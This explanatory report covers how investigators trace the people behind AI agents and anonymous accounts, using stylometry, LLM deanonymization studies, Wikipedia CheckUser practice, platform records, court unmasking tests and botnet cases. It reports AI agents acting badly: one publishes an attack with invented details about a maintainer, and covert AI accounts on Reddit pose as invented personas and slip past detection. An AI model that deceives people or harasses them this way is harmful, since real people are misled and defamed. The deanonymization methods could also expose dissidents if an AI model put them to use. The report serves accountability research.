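Real systems combine many features, which are rarely independent, so researchers usually train a classifier instead of multiplying ratios. They then calibrate it on texts by known authors to learn how often an attribution with a given score is correct.

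A language model can also replace the counts. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models, each on the books of a different author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the 15th Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

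*Authorship Attribution*, by Koppel, Schler and Argamon, describes the simplest problem as one with a few candidates, plenty of writing by each and a fairly long disputed text. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, by Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), reports on a much harder one, with 100,000 bloggers as candidates. The program named the right author about 20% of the time, rising to between 30% and 35% for authors with 40 to 50 known posts. When it was allowed to abstain, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about 10% of the authors, according to Narayanan's blog post. That is about 10,000 correct names and up to 2,500 wrong ones.

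Stylometry is less accurate when the known and disputed texts come from different settings. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (2016) reports that accuracy fell from 83.5% to 34.3% when the texts came from different platforms, though better methods raised it to as much as 70%. In an agent case, the known writing might be a suspect's work emails, while the disputed text is a list of instructions to a chatbot.

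### Matching people by facts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, match people mainly by what they say. Their method has four steps:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises the identifying details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search: another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and a program finds the closest candidates.
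3. Reason: a language model picks the likeliest candidate from this shortlist or rejects them all. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the researchers rank the matches by confidence and set a threshold, below which the system names nobody.

In one test, researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts of 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to those accounts. When the method was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the people. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an older method found 0.1%. When only 90% of the matches had to be correct, the full method found 54.2%. LinkedIn profiles consist largely of jobs and schools, so writing style can't have contributed much to these matches.

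Another test used only people's opinions of films. The researchers separated 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a general film forum from their activity in several specialist ones, then tried to match the two. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of users overall, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both. In a third test, they tried to match Reddit users' older comments with comments from at least a year later, and succeeded for a third of the users at 99% precision.

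Researchers also gave an AI agent web access but no list of candidates. From summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts, it correctly named 226 people and wrongly named 25. This cost $1 to $4 per account.

These Hacker News users had all linked their LinkedIn profiles publicly, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who gives an agent its own accounts and machine, as Rathbun's operator did, would probably leave fewer facts to match.

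### Naming an author from one text

A language model can sometimes name a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. It also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

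The model can identify people whose writing was probably in its training data. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. An operator who has written little in public would be hard to identify this way.

Facts and style are hard to separate in these results. Given 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of them from five keywords about the topic, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Knowing who works on a subject therefore explains much of the success. Some of the gain from the full text also comes from facts, since researchers often cite their own work. In journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% when it did not.

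An investigator can use personal details to find candidates and writing style to choose between them. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that does this by searching the web for possible authors, collecting samples of their writing, and comparing measured features of style.

### What survives when a model writes the text

Most of an agent's public prose comes from its model. Even when a person writes the first draft, a model can remove most of that person's style by rewriting it. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained a classifier on people's original writing and tested it on messages before and after a language model rewrote them to sound clear and professional.

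| Type of writing | Candidate authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news articles remained easy to attribute after rewriting because each journalist covered a particular subject, which did not change. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not restore most of the lost style in the other texts.

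Among 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify everyone, while accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off near 50% as more were added. That is ten times better than guessing, so having an agent polish drafts does not reliably hide their author among 20 suspects. An investigator who knew which model the agent used could also have that model rewrite the suspects' known writing before comparing, which might recover some of the lost accuracy.

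*Voice Under Revision* (2026) shows why an author's style disappears when a model rewrites their text. Three recent models rewrote 300 personal stories, and all three shifted the same 13 features in the same direction. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. A program correctly matched rewrites to their originals 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

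An agent often writes from a brief instruction or none at all, so its text shows even less of the operator's style. Desai and colleagues similarly found that models named the human reviewer for only 1% to 4% of journal reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated.

Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' tweets on 43 traits. They found significant correlations for 37 traits, the strongest of which was 0.174, for the use of capital letters. A correlation of that size provides roughly 0.02 bits of information about the owner. Even if all 37 traits were independent and correlated that strongly, together they would provide less than one bit, and picking out one owner among 10,659 takes 13.4 bits. The correlations show that owners influence their agents but are far too weak to identify anyone.

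The personal details that many Moltbook agents disclosed about their owners are much more useful. Lermen and colleagues' method could search for a person who fits several of these details, whether the agent or its owner chose the words. An agent might have invented some of them, though, so an investigator would need to check them against other sources.

An agent's prose can also suggest which company made its model, and so which company to ask about the agent. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. An investigator who relied on that result would ask Anthropic about an agent that ran on Moonshot's model.

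### Human ideas in a model's words

In a case like Rathbun's, an investigator also wants to know whether a person had the idea for a post that a model wrote. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately whether a text's ideas and its prose came from a human or an AI. On texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a human 99.3% of the time and the prose to an AI 81.2% of the time.

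This high score would probably not carry over to Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The mixed texts in the test were human writing that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes very lightly, so they contained many human decisions about what to say. An operator who typed "attack this man" would have contributed one idea and left the rest to the model. The models also treated precise factual detail as a sign of human ideas, but the agent could find such detail by searching the web. A verdict of "AI ideas" would therefore fit both an unprompted attack and one the operator had ordered with a three-word prompt.

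### Instructions and persona files

An operator's own words mostly go to the model vendor as instructions. These are often very short but still contain some identifying information. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, collected 20 ChatGPT prompts from each of 1,034 users, with a median length of 98 characters. Their best system matched 64.2% of unseen prompts to the right user.

That test assumed that the true author was among the known users. When a system had to decide whether a prompt came from a known user, the best method wrongly accepted about 38% of outsiders and rejected about the same share of known users. The method also relied on word counts, which reflect topics as well as habits, so it may have recognised people partly because they kept asking about the same thing. Ten traditional measures of style, such as word length and punctuation, correctly attributed only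 24.9% of prompts when used alone. The dataset identified users by network address, so one "user" could be a household or an office.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied a situation closer to that of an agent's operator. If someone uses a vendor under their own name and later reaches it through a service that hides their identity, the vendor could compare the anonymous prompts with the older, named conversations. They tested this on developers' sessions with AI coding agents, after removing usernames, project names, links and file paths. They correctly matched at least one session for 50% to 75% of the developers who had earlier sessions on record, while wrongly matching 10% of those who had none. They matched about 10% of ordinary chatbot users.

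The coding result comes from only about 30 known developers, and a single correct session was enough to count as a success. With 100 known developers and 1,000 outsiders, the same rates would produce 50 to 75 correct identifications and 100 false ones. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style barely reduced the success rate, which suggests that identification depended heavily on subject matter. If someone works on the same unusual project under two accounts, the accounts are easy to link, however they phrase their requests.

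Only someone with access to the vendor's logs or the operator's machine can compare prompts in this way. The public usually has less evidence. Rathbun's operator quoted a few instructions of several words each, which are too short for a reliable comparison. The unsigned message and the persona file are longer, but an investigator would need samples of suspects' writing to compare them with.

The choice of projects is another possible clue. Rathbun's operator said they wanted an agent to fix scientific software, which hints at a background in science or programming. But many thousands of people share that background, and the agent picked the individual projects itself.

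### Copied text, imitation and missing authors

A persona file can mix stock text with lines written by the operator and the agent. An investigator should first remove every line that matches a public template, because otherwise two strangers who installed the same software will seem to share a style. Emails have a similar problem. When Malik and Awan removed quoted text and names in sign-offs from their email collection, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, so its earlier accuracy had depended partly on that text.

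Short samples cause errors too. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of stories over 4,000 words. Most comments and chat messages are much shorter than 500 words.

Someone might also imitate an innocent person's writing. According to *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o could not do this reliably, even with samples of the person's writing. Systems that test whether two texts share an author could still distinguish its imitations from the person's own writing, though less confidently for emails than for tweets.

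Newer models may be better at imitating a person's writing style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written them. Among 166 users who were very familiar to the model and whom it had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the target in 74 cases. This is a good reason not to accuse someone just because a chatbot named them, but it does not show that a specialised system or a friend of the target would be fooled, because the same model wrote and judged the comments.

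It is harder to detect that the true author is missing from the list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a public list of 3,672 conference reviewers and required it to choose from the list. Its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. But reviewers who had opted out of the list wrote about 16% of the reviews, so any name the model gave for those reviews was bound to be wrong.

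Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of missing authors:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, the system names the right person at rate T and a wrong person at rate M. When the right person is not among the candidates, it names somebody at rate F.

They report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the method could still find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision. That estimate is fragile because a single false name in the 5,000 searches they ran without a true match would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The 90% figure therefore requires that the system named no one in those searches, and even then the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%, and nearly everyone the system named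 would be the wrong person.

### The danger to dissidents and whistleblowers

Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2012 that their method could unmask an anonymous blogger or whistleblower who did not disguise their style. Lermen and colleagues add that governments could use language models to link pseudonymous accounts to dissidents, journalists and activists. Desai and colleagues also mention survivors of abuse, and reviewers who might face retaliation for rejecting a paper.

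The objection is especially serious because these tools work better on such people than on agent operators. A dissident usually writes their own posts, often about their own life, while an operator can let a model write everything. Mistakes may also matter less to a repressive government than to a court, because the government may question everyone it identifies even if one in ten is misidentified.

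Both research teams defend publication by arguing that anyone can already do this with public models, so people need to know about the risk. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data, while Desai and colleagues published their prompts after telling Anthropic and OpenAI about the findings.

Vendors could make their models refuse such requests. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through a programming interface. Refusals would probably be less effective against Lermen and colleagues' method, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

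A whistleblower can also have a model rewrite their text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, rewriting cut the share of private reviews that models could attribute from about 41% to 15%. Rewriting would not hide a fact that only three people in an office knew. The model's vendor might also keep a log of the original draft, unless the whistleblower ran the model on their own computer.

The objection is weaker when platform records have already narrowed an agent's possible operators to a few accounts. An investigator can then compare the account holders' writing with the agent's persona file without profiling thousands of uninvolved people, and stylometry is most accurate when there are few candidates.

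## Sockpuppets on Wikipedia and AI accounts on Reddit: what platforms can see

Comparing writing styles works best on a short list of suspects, and an investigator usually needs a platform's private records to narrow it that far. Most platforms keep both their records and their methods secret. On Wikipedia, volunteers debate in public which accounts share an owner, and a few of them can check private data. They were looking for sockpuppets, accounts whose owners hide that they also run others, long before language models could edit articles.

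### Public evidence before private data

A Wikipedia editor who suspects that two accounts belong to one person opens a case and presents public evidence, such as edits in which both accounts made the same unusual change. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, volunteers will not investigate vague submissions. A clerk or an administrator compares the accounts' behaviour and decides whether they are probably connected.

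If the behaviour is inconclusive, the editor can ask for help from a CheckUser, one of a small group of trusted volunteers with access to a tool of the same name. According to Wikimedia, the tool shows IP addresses, the text a browser sends to identify itself, further details about the browser and device, and a header in which some proxies pass on a visitor's original IP address. A CheckUser can also look up an IP address and list every account that edited from it. The data expires after about three months.

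Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* requires evidence of likely abuse and a good reason why private data is needed to resolve it before the CheckUser tool can be used. These conditions protect editors' privacy and limit false matches. About 35,000 people edited the English Wikipedia in a typical month of 2015. If 1% of unrelated accounts shared a network and a browser version with a suspect, a CheckUser who compared the suspect with all of those editors would find about 350 innocent matches.

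Under Wikipedia's CheckUser policy, CheckUsers can report that one account is, is not or may be the same as another, usually without disclosing the IP addresses. Their labels range from "confirmed" through "likely" and "possible" to "unrelated". Two accounts on the same proxy may belong to different people, since strangers use the same proxies.

Even a "confirmed" finding only links one username to another. Ladsgroup (2022), a volunteer who builds tools for CheckUsers, writes that an IP address can reveal where an editor lives and perhaps where they study or work. But a strict policy forbids CheckUsers from sharing this information, and Wikipedia doesn't need a name to block an account.

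Public evidence is sometimes more useful than the platform's private data. In 2021 an account called Eostrix stood for election as a Wikipedia administrator, and other editors concluded that it belonged to Icewhiz, a banned user. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that members of an outside discussion site claimed both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit". The spelling could not identify anyone alone, but it was good support for an existing suspicion. Some editors then wanted automatic checks on every candidate. Opponents argued that CheckUser data would not have exposed Eostrix. They had a point, because the tool has nothing left to compare once an old account has been inactive for more than three months.

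An AI agent would probably not have written "all be it", so investigators can compare what the edits do instead. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) describes software that groups edits by meaning. One group contained four known sockpuppets and nine other editors who had made similar edits. The sockpuppets' edits all updated a table of statistics, including army sizes, on the page about relations between Russia and Ukraine. ISD suggests using such groups to choose accounts for closer examination, which seems right. This caution matters even more with agents, because two strangers who give the same model the same job may well get nearly the same edit.

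Outsiders can see less on Wikipedia than they could on DseWiki, where public IP addresses helped volunteers trace the agents to OpenAI. Wikipedia now gives people who edit without registering a temporary account, and only users with special access can see the IP address behind it. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* explains that these users may use the addresses only to deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other violations. This is fairer to ordinary visitors, but researchers without that access could not repeat the DseWiki investigation on Wikipedia.

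### The Orangemoody network

In 2015 volunteers spent two months on what became Wikipedia's best-known sockpuppet case. They blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles the accounts had created (Price, 2015, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*). The network got its name from Orangemoody, the first account they found.

Whoever ran the accounts looked for rejected or deleted Wikipedia articles about businesses and artists. Somebody, sometimes posing as a Wikipedia administrator, then asked the subjects for money to publish and protect the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation considered the edits similar enough to suggest one coordinated group.

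Promotional articles are common, so a similar tone alone would be weak evidence. The sequence of events was much more distinctive. An account that revives a rejected draft shortly before the draft's subject receives a demand for payment has probably been in contact with whoever sent the demand. Investigators can start with one draft, identify the accounts that edited it, and then use CheckUser to find other accounts on the same IP addresses.

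When investigators work outwards from one account to others linked to it, one mistaken link can wrongly bring in every account connected through it. Checking each account's own edits separately reduces this risk, because an innocent editor who happened to share an address would probably not be reviving rejected drafts.

The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015) notes that the Foundation's staff took an active part, whereas in a similar case in 2013 they had only monitored the volunteers' work. Even so, the public finding was about a group, and nobody appears to have publicly named the people who ran it. The 381 accounts could have belonged to one person or to a company with a large staff.

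The victims may have had better evidence of identity than Wikipedia did. A business that paid had a record of where the money went, which police could trace to an account holder, while CheckUser data could at best lead police to an internet connection.

### Finding sockpuppets in bulk

Wikipedia's volunteers mostly examine accounts that somebody has already noticed. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues looked for sockpuppets across whole communities. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave them complete records from nine of these sections, including CNN's and Fox News's. The data covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, each with an anonymised IP address.

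The researchers borrowed their method from Wikipedia's administrators. Two accounts counted as sockpuppets if they had posted in the same discussion, from the same IP address and within 15 minutes of each other, in at least three different discussions. The researchers first removed the 5% of IP addresses used by the most accounts, because a whole company or even a country can share one. They also removed the 5% of accounts with the most addresses. They found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

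The private data also gave some support to these labels. Email addresses within a pair were 50% more similar than those of two random users, while display names were only 25% more similar. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people take more care over the name everyone sees than over an address only administrators see.

They then trained a classifier to find sockpuppets from their activity, their writing and other users' reactions, without the IP addresses. For a single account, the AUROC was 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. When the classifier was given one known sockpuppet and had to tell its partner from an ordinary user, the AUROC was 0.91.

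The first result is of little use for searching a whole community for sockpuppets. A test with an AUROC of 0.68 might catch half of the sockpuppets while flagging a quarter of everyone else. Across these nine communities, it would flag about 1,800 sockpuppets and 720,000 ordinary users, or roughly 400 ordinary users for each sockpuppet.

The second result is much better but partly circular, because the researchers defined sockpuppets as accounts that comment together and gave the classifier the number of discussions two accounts shared as one of its clues. The classifier would probably do worse on an owner who kept the accounts in separate discussions. The definition also covers some innocent people. A couple who read the same news site at home and both comment on it in the evening could easily meet the rule three times.

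Owning two accounts also doesn't prove deception. In 403 of the 1,350 groups that Kumar and colleagues sorted by display name, the names were almost identical, so the owners were making little effort to hide the connection. An operator who runs three agents under similar names may not be trying to hide it either.

### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive a language model would be to people who did not know they were talking to one.

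Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes software that generated 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner. In one version of the experiment, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. By March 2025 the accounts had commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. Depending on the version, between 9% and 18% of the comments won a delta, compared with 3% of human users' comments.

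Some of the comments came from accounts with invented identities. One posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

#### What Reddit caught

The researchers said they started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A shadow-banned account still works for its owner, but nobody else sees its posts. The other 13 accounts stayed active for months.

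Reddit therefore caught 62% of the accounts but did not find the experiment. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company learned of it only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Lee also said that Reddit had detected "many of these fake accounts". Reddit could have done so without discovering the experiment, because a spam filter can hide a new account without anyone checking who owns it or what other accounts they run.

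Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that nobody has explained why 13 accounts survived. If Reddit had linked the other 21 through a shared address or device, it would probably have found these 13 too, unless the researchers had set them up differently. So it seems more likely that the filter judged each account separately.

The surviving accounts gave investigators very little evidence. The researchers said the accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be the combined figure, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. So each account posted little more than once a day, on a forum with 7,000 daily posts. Software also waited a random time before each comment, usually about 15 minutes and never less than ten, so the speed of the replies did not reveal that they were automated.

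The method Kumar and colleagues used would probably have missed them too. It relies on accounts repeatedly appearing in the same discussion, but the Zurich system selected only one reply to each post. A detector for AI text would not have solved the problem either. If it caught 90% of the AI comments and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would have flagged about 14 of the researchers' comments and 70 comments by other people each day.

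According to the draft, no user raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments, but users who suspected a bot may not have replied.

#### How the moderators learned of it

The researchers sent the moderators a notice as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, along with a draft of the results, and the moderators informed the forum in late April 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* at first described the researchers as people "who say they are from the University of Zurich". The university then confirmed that its ethics committee had reviewed the project. This made the attribution about as certain as OpenAI's admission did for the wiki agents, and in both cases the confirmation came from the organisation responsible.

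Without the notice, the models would have been little help to an investigator. The system mixed replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. One version used a copy of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style. A vendor's logs would have contained many replies that never appeared on Reddit and lacked some that did.

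The researchers' names stayed out of the public reports because they had asked the moderators for anonymity, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The draft doesn't name them either, and they wrote from an anonymous email account. When Retraction Watch sent a question to that account, the reply referred it to the university's press office.

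Unlike MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, the researchers were known to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning, according to the moderators. Reddit sent its legal demands to the university and the team without needing to trace an IP address. Whether the warning was enough is less clear. The university's ethics commission thought the study's risks were minimal and its insights important, but Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

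The evidence of what the humans knew is also unusually good. The researchers said they checked every comment before it was posted, so a person approved the invented rape story. The ethics committee had advised them to follow all the platform's rules, and they admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI comments. The public still cannot tell which team member approved which comment.

### What an account's records can prove

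Reddit could have investigated the 34 accounts much as a CheckUser would on Wikipedia. A commercial platform often has more data than Wikipedia does, but each kind of record has its own weakness.

| Record | Where it can lead | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration email | The mail provider, and other accounts with the same address | A new mailbox that the operator used only once |
| Phone number | The phone company and its subscriber | A prepaid card, or a service that rents out numbers to receive codes |
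| IP history | An internet provider or employer, and the times of each login | A proxy, or a network that many people share |
| Device and browser | Other accounts on the same machine | A rented cloud machine with the same settings as thousands of others |
| Payment | A bank, which has usually checked the customer's identity | A stolen or prepaid card; a free account has no payment at all |
| Recovery address | An older, often personal mailbox | A blank field, or the address of a previous owner |

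The payment record is usually the best of these, because a bank must verify its customers' identities. The recovery address can be surprisingly good, since people who don't want to lose the account have a reason to enter a mailbox they really use.

A proxy replaces the operator's IP address with its own. The investigator then has to ask the proxy company, which may keep no logs or may be in a country that ignores the request. But the operator has to use the proxy every time, because one login from home among 500 may be enough to identify them. The full login history is therefore more useful than the latest address. Some proxies route traffic through people's home connections without their knowledge. The address then looks like an ordinary household's, and the police may visit the wrong family.

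On a shared network, the IP address is correct but is shared by too many people to identify one. If the Zurich researchers had used their university's network, Reddit could have linked the accounts to the university but not to one person among its thousands of staff and students. The university might have been able to narrow the search using its own logs.

Rented and bought accounts are harder to trace because the email address, phone number and first year of logins are genuine but belong to the seller. An investigator should look for a date when several records changed together, for example when a new device, country and recovery address all appeared in the same week. Earlier records describe the seller, who may at least know how the buyer paid.

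Some of these records are less informative when an agent uses the account, even if its operator is not trying to hide. The agent may log in only from a rented server, whose address and browser settings don't reveal the operator's home. But the operator still had to create the account and may have done that from their own laptop, so the first session is often the most useful one to request.

### Getting the records through a court

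US police can get basic subscriber records with a subpoena, and need a court order or a warrant for more, as in GitHub's case. A private claimant who doesn't know the account holder's name has to sue "John Doe", ask the court for permission to gather evidence early, and subpoena the platform. The platform normally tells the account holder, who can oppose the subpoena anonymously through a lawyer. If the claimant wins, the platform may hand over only an email address and some IP addresses, and the claimant then has to subpoena the email and internet providers. Federal law generally stops a provider from giving a civil claimant the contents of private messages, so a lawsuit can identify the account holder but does little to show what they told the agent to do.

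Americans have a constitutional right to speak anonymously, so courts ask for more than a complaint before they unmask a speaker. Two state cases set out the best-known tests.

*Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001) concerned anonymous posts about a software company on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey appeals court required a claimant to:

1. try to notify the anonymous poster, for example on the same message board, and allow time to respond;
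2. identify the exact statements at issue;
3. show a valid legal claim and produce some evidence for each part of it.

Even if the claimant does all this, the judge still weighs the strength of the case and the need to identify the poster against the poster's right to anonymity. Dendrite failed at the third step against one poster because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware sued over insulting posts on a local website. The website's owner supplied an IP address that led to the internet provider Comcast. Comcast notified its customer, who went to court to stay anonymous. Delaware's supreme court kept the notice requirement and asked for enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, meaning that a jury could reasonably find for the claimant. A public figure need not yet prove that the speaker knew the statement was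 false, since that is hard to prove about a stranger. The court dropped the final weighing of interests because it thought the evidence test already balanced those interests. The councillor lost because the court found that no reasonable reader would take the posts as fact rather than opinion.

Scott Shambaugh would have had trouble meeting either test. By March 2026 he thought the untrue parts of Rathbun's attack had not materially damaged his reputation, and Dendrite lost because it had not proved harm. Much of the attack was also opinion about his motives, as in *Cahill*, although the invented details might have counted as statements of fact.

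Both tests protect a speaker, but neither court had to consider whether an AI agent's post is its operator's speech. Rathbun's operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. If that is true, the post may not be the operator's speech. If the operator claimed it as their own to stay anonymous, they would undermine their defence that the agent acted alone. A court might avoid the problem by applying the usual test to the account holder, whoever or whatever wrote the words. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on unmasking an AI agent's operator.

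The tests matter much less when an agent breaks into a server. Hacking is not protected speech, so a claimant with good logs should find it easier to get a subpoena than someone an agent has insulted would.

In England, a claimant can ask for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a third party that has become mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, reveal who was responsible. The order is named after a 1974 case in which a company wanted to know who was importing a chemical that infringed its patent. The claimant must show an arguable case that somebody has wronged them and that the order is necessary and proportionate. In *Sheffield Wednesday v. Hargreaves* (2007), a football club wanted the names of fans who had criticised its management on a message board. The judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations and refused it for posts that were merely abusive or looked like jokes.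 The English threshold is lower than *Cahill*'s, because an arguable case requires less evidence than one that could go to a jury.

Under EU rules adopted in 2023 and due to apply from August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. A prosecutor can order subscriber details for any criminal offence, whereas an order for private messages requires a judge's approval and a more serious offence. The deadline should help with records that expire quickly, but a platform can still hand over only what the operator gave it.

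## Botnets and attack agents: operators exposed by their own infrastructure

A court can order a platform to identify an account holder, but some attacks don't come from an account. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that follow commands from one controller. CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* reports that the Kimwolf botnet took over more than two million Android TV devices. Its operators rented them out to people who wanted to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. The addresses in that traffic belonged to the owners of the hijacked devices, so tracing them led only to other victims.

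### Pivoting from a nickname to a name

The person who controlled Kimwolf used the nickname "Dort". In February 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs tried to identify Dort (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). He used pivoting, in which an investigator searches for one identifier, such as an email address, finds other accounts that share it, and then searches for the identifiers on those accounts. Krebs relied on public posts and on companies that collect data from breached websites.

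| Pivot | What Krebs found | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned post to nicknames | A 2020 post about Dort listed two other nicknames, including "CPacket" | The author could be mistaken or malicious |
| Nickname to email address | A GitHub account from 2017 used the names Dort and CPacket | Two people can pick the same nickname, or one can copy another's |
| Email address to forum accounts | The address had opened accounts on two crime forums from one Canadian IP address | Several people can share a connection or a mailbox |
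| Password to second email address | Only one other address in a breach collection had the same password | People share computers, and thieves take over accounts |
| Second email address to real name | Somebody had used it in 2015 to register websites under a Canadian man's name | Anyone can type in another person's name |

The unsigned post is the weakest evidence, but Krebs's conclusion hardly depends on it because the GitHub account connects the first two nicknames by itself. Krebs also noticed that digits in the second email address matched the birth date in the post, but this adds little because the post's author might have guessed the date from the address.

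The password is much better evidence. Millions of people use common passwords like "123456", but two unrelated people are unlikely to invent the same unusual one. Even an unusual password may identify a computer rather than a person. Breach data suggested that other people had once used the suspect's machine, which might explain why one of his passwords was also linked to their accounts.

Krebs also had a clue from a separate source. In 2022 another hacker had referred to Dort by the same first name that appeared on the website registrations. If one man in a hundred has that name, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 100.

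The larger problem is that nearly all of these records are from 2015 to 2022, years before Kimwolf's attacks. They are good evidence only of who used the nickname at that time. The suspect told Krebs that he had given up the internet after 2021 and that somebody must have taken over his old accounts. Krebs replied that the suspect sounded remarkably similar to Dort in a recording from September 2022, and the suspect said that someone had probably cloned his voice. A comparison by ear is weak evidence, particularly from a journalist whom Dort had been threatening. Even if Krebs was right, it would show only that the suspect was still Dort in 2022.

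In May 2026 Canadian officers arrested the man Krebs had named, and prosecutors in Canada and the US charged him. Police had records from the relevant period. An affidavit quoted by CyberScoop describes IP addresses shared by a Google account in his real name, other Google accounts, and Discord accounts that supported Kimwolf. Cookies, small files that websites store in a browser, indicated that the same machine had used the Google accounts. The Discord accounts also shared addresses with Kimwolf's control server. Those addresses seem to have belonged to proxies, but he did not always use one. According to iPhone in Canada's *23-Year-Old Canadian Behind Massive KimWolf Botnet Arrested* (2026), prosecutors noted that he had used his personal Gmail and the criminal Discord accounts from his home connection.

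KrebsOnSecurity reports that investigators also obtained payment and messaging records through legal process. If these records are as described, they make an impersonator much less likely, though the charges are not a conviction.

Court records indicated that Kimwolf was running again after police seized its servers in March. The restart doesn't show whether police had the right man, because the suspect was free until his arrest in May. Other people may also have been able to run the botnet, since investigators described him only as "a principal administrator".

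### BabidiGhost: 1,801 orders and no name

An attacker who uses an AI agent has to give it instructions, and the software that runs the agent may save all of them. In November 2026 the security firm SOCRadar found a server in France whose home directory was open to anyone on the internet. The directory held the agent's persona file, the operator's prompts and command history, and about 10 gigabytes of stolen data. SOCRadar calls the operator BabidiGhost.

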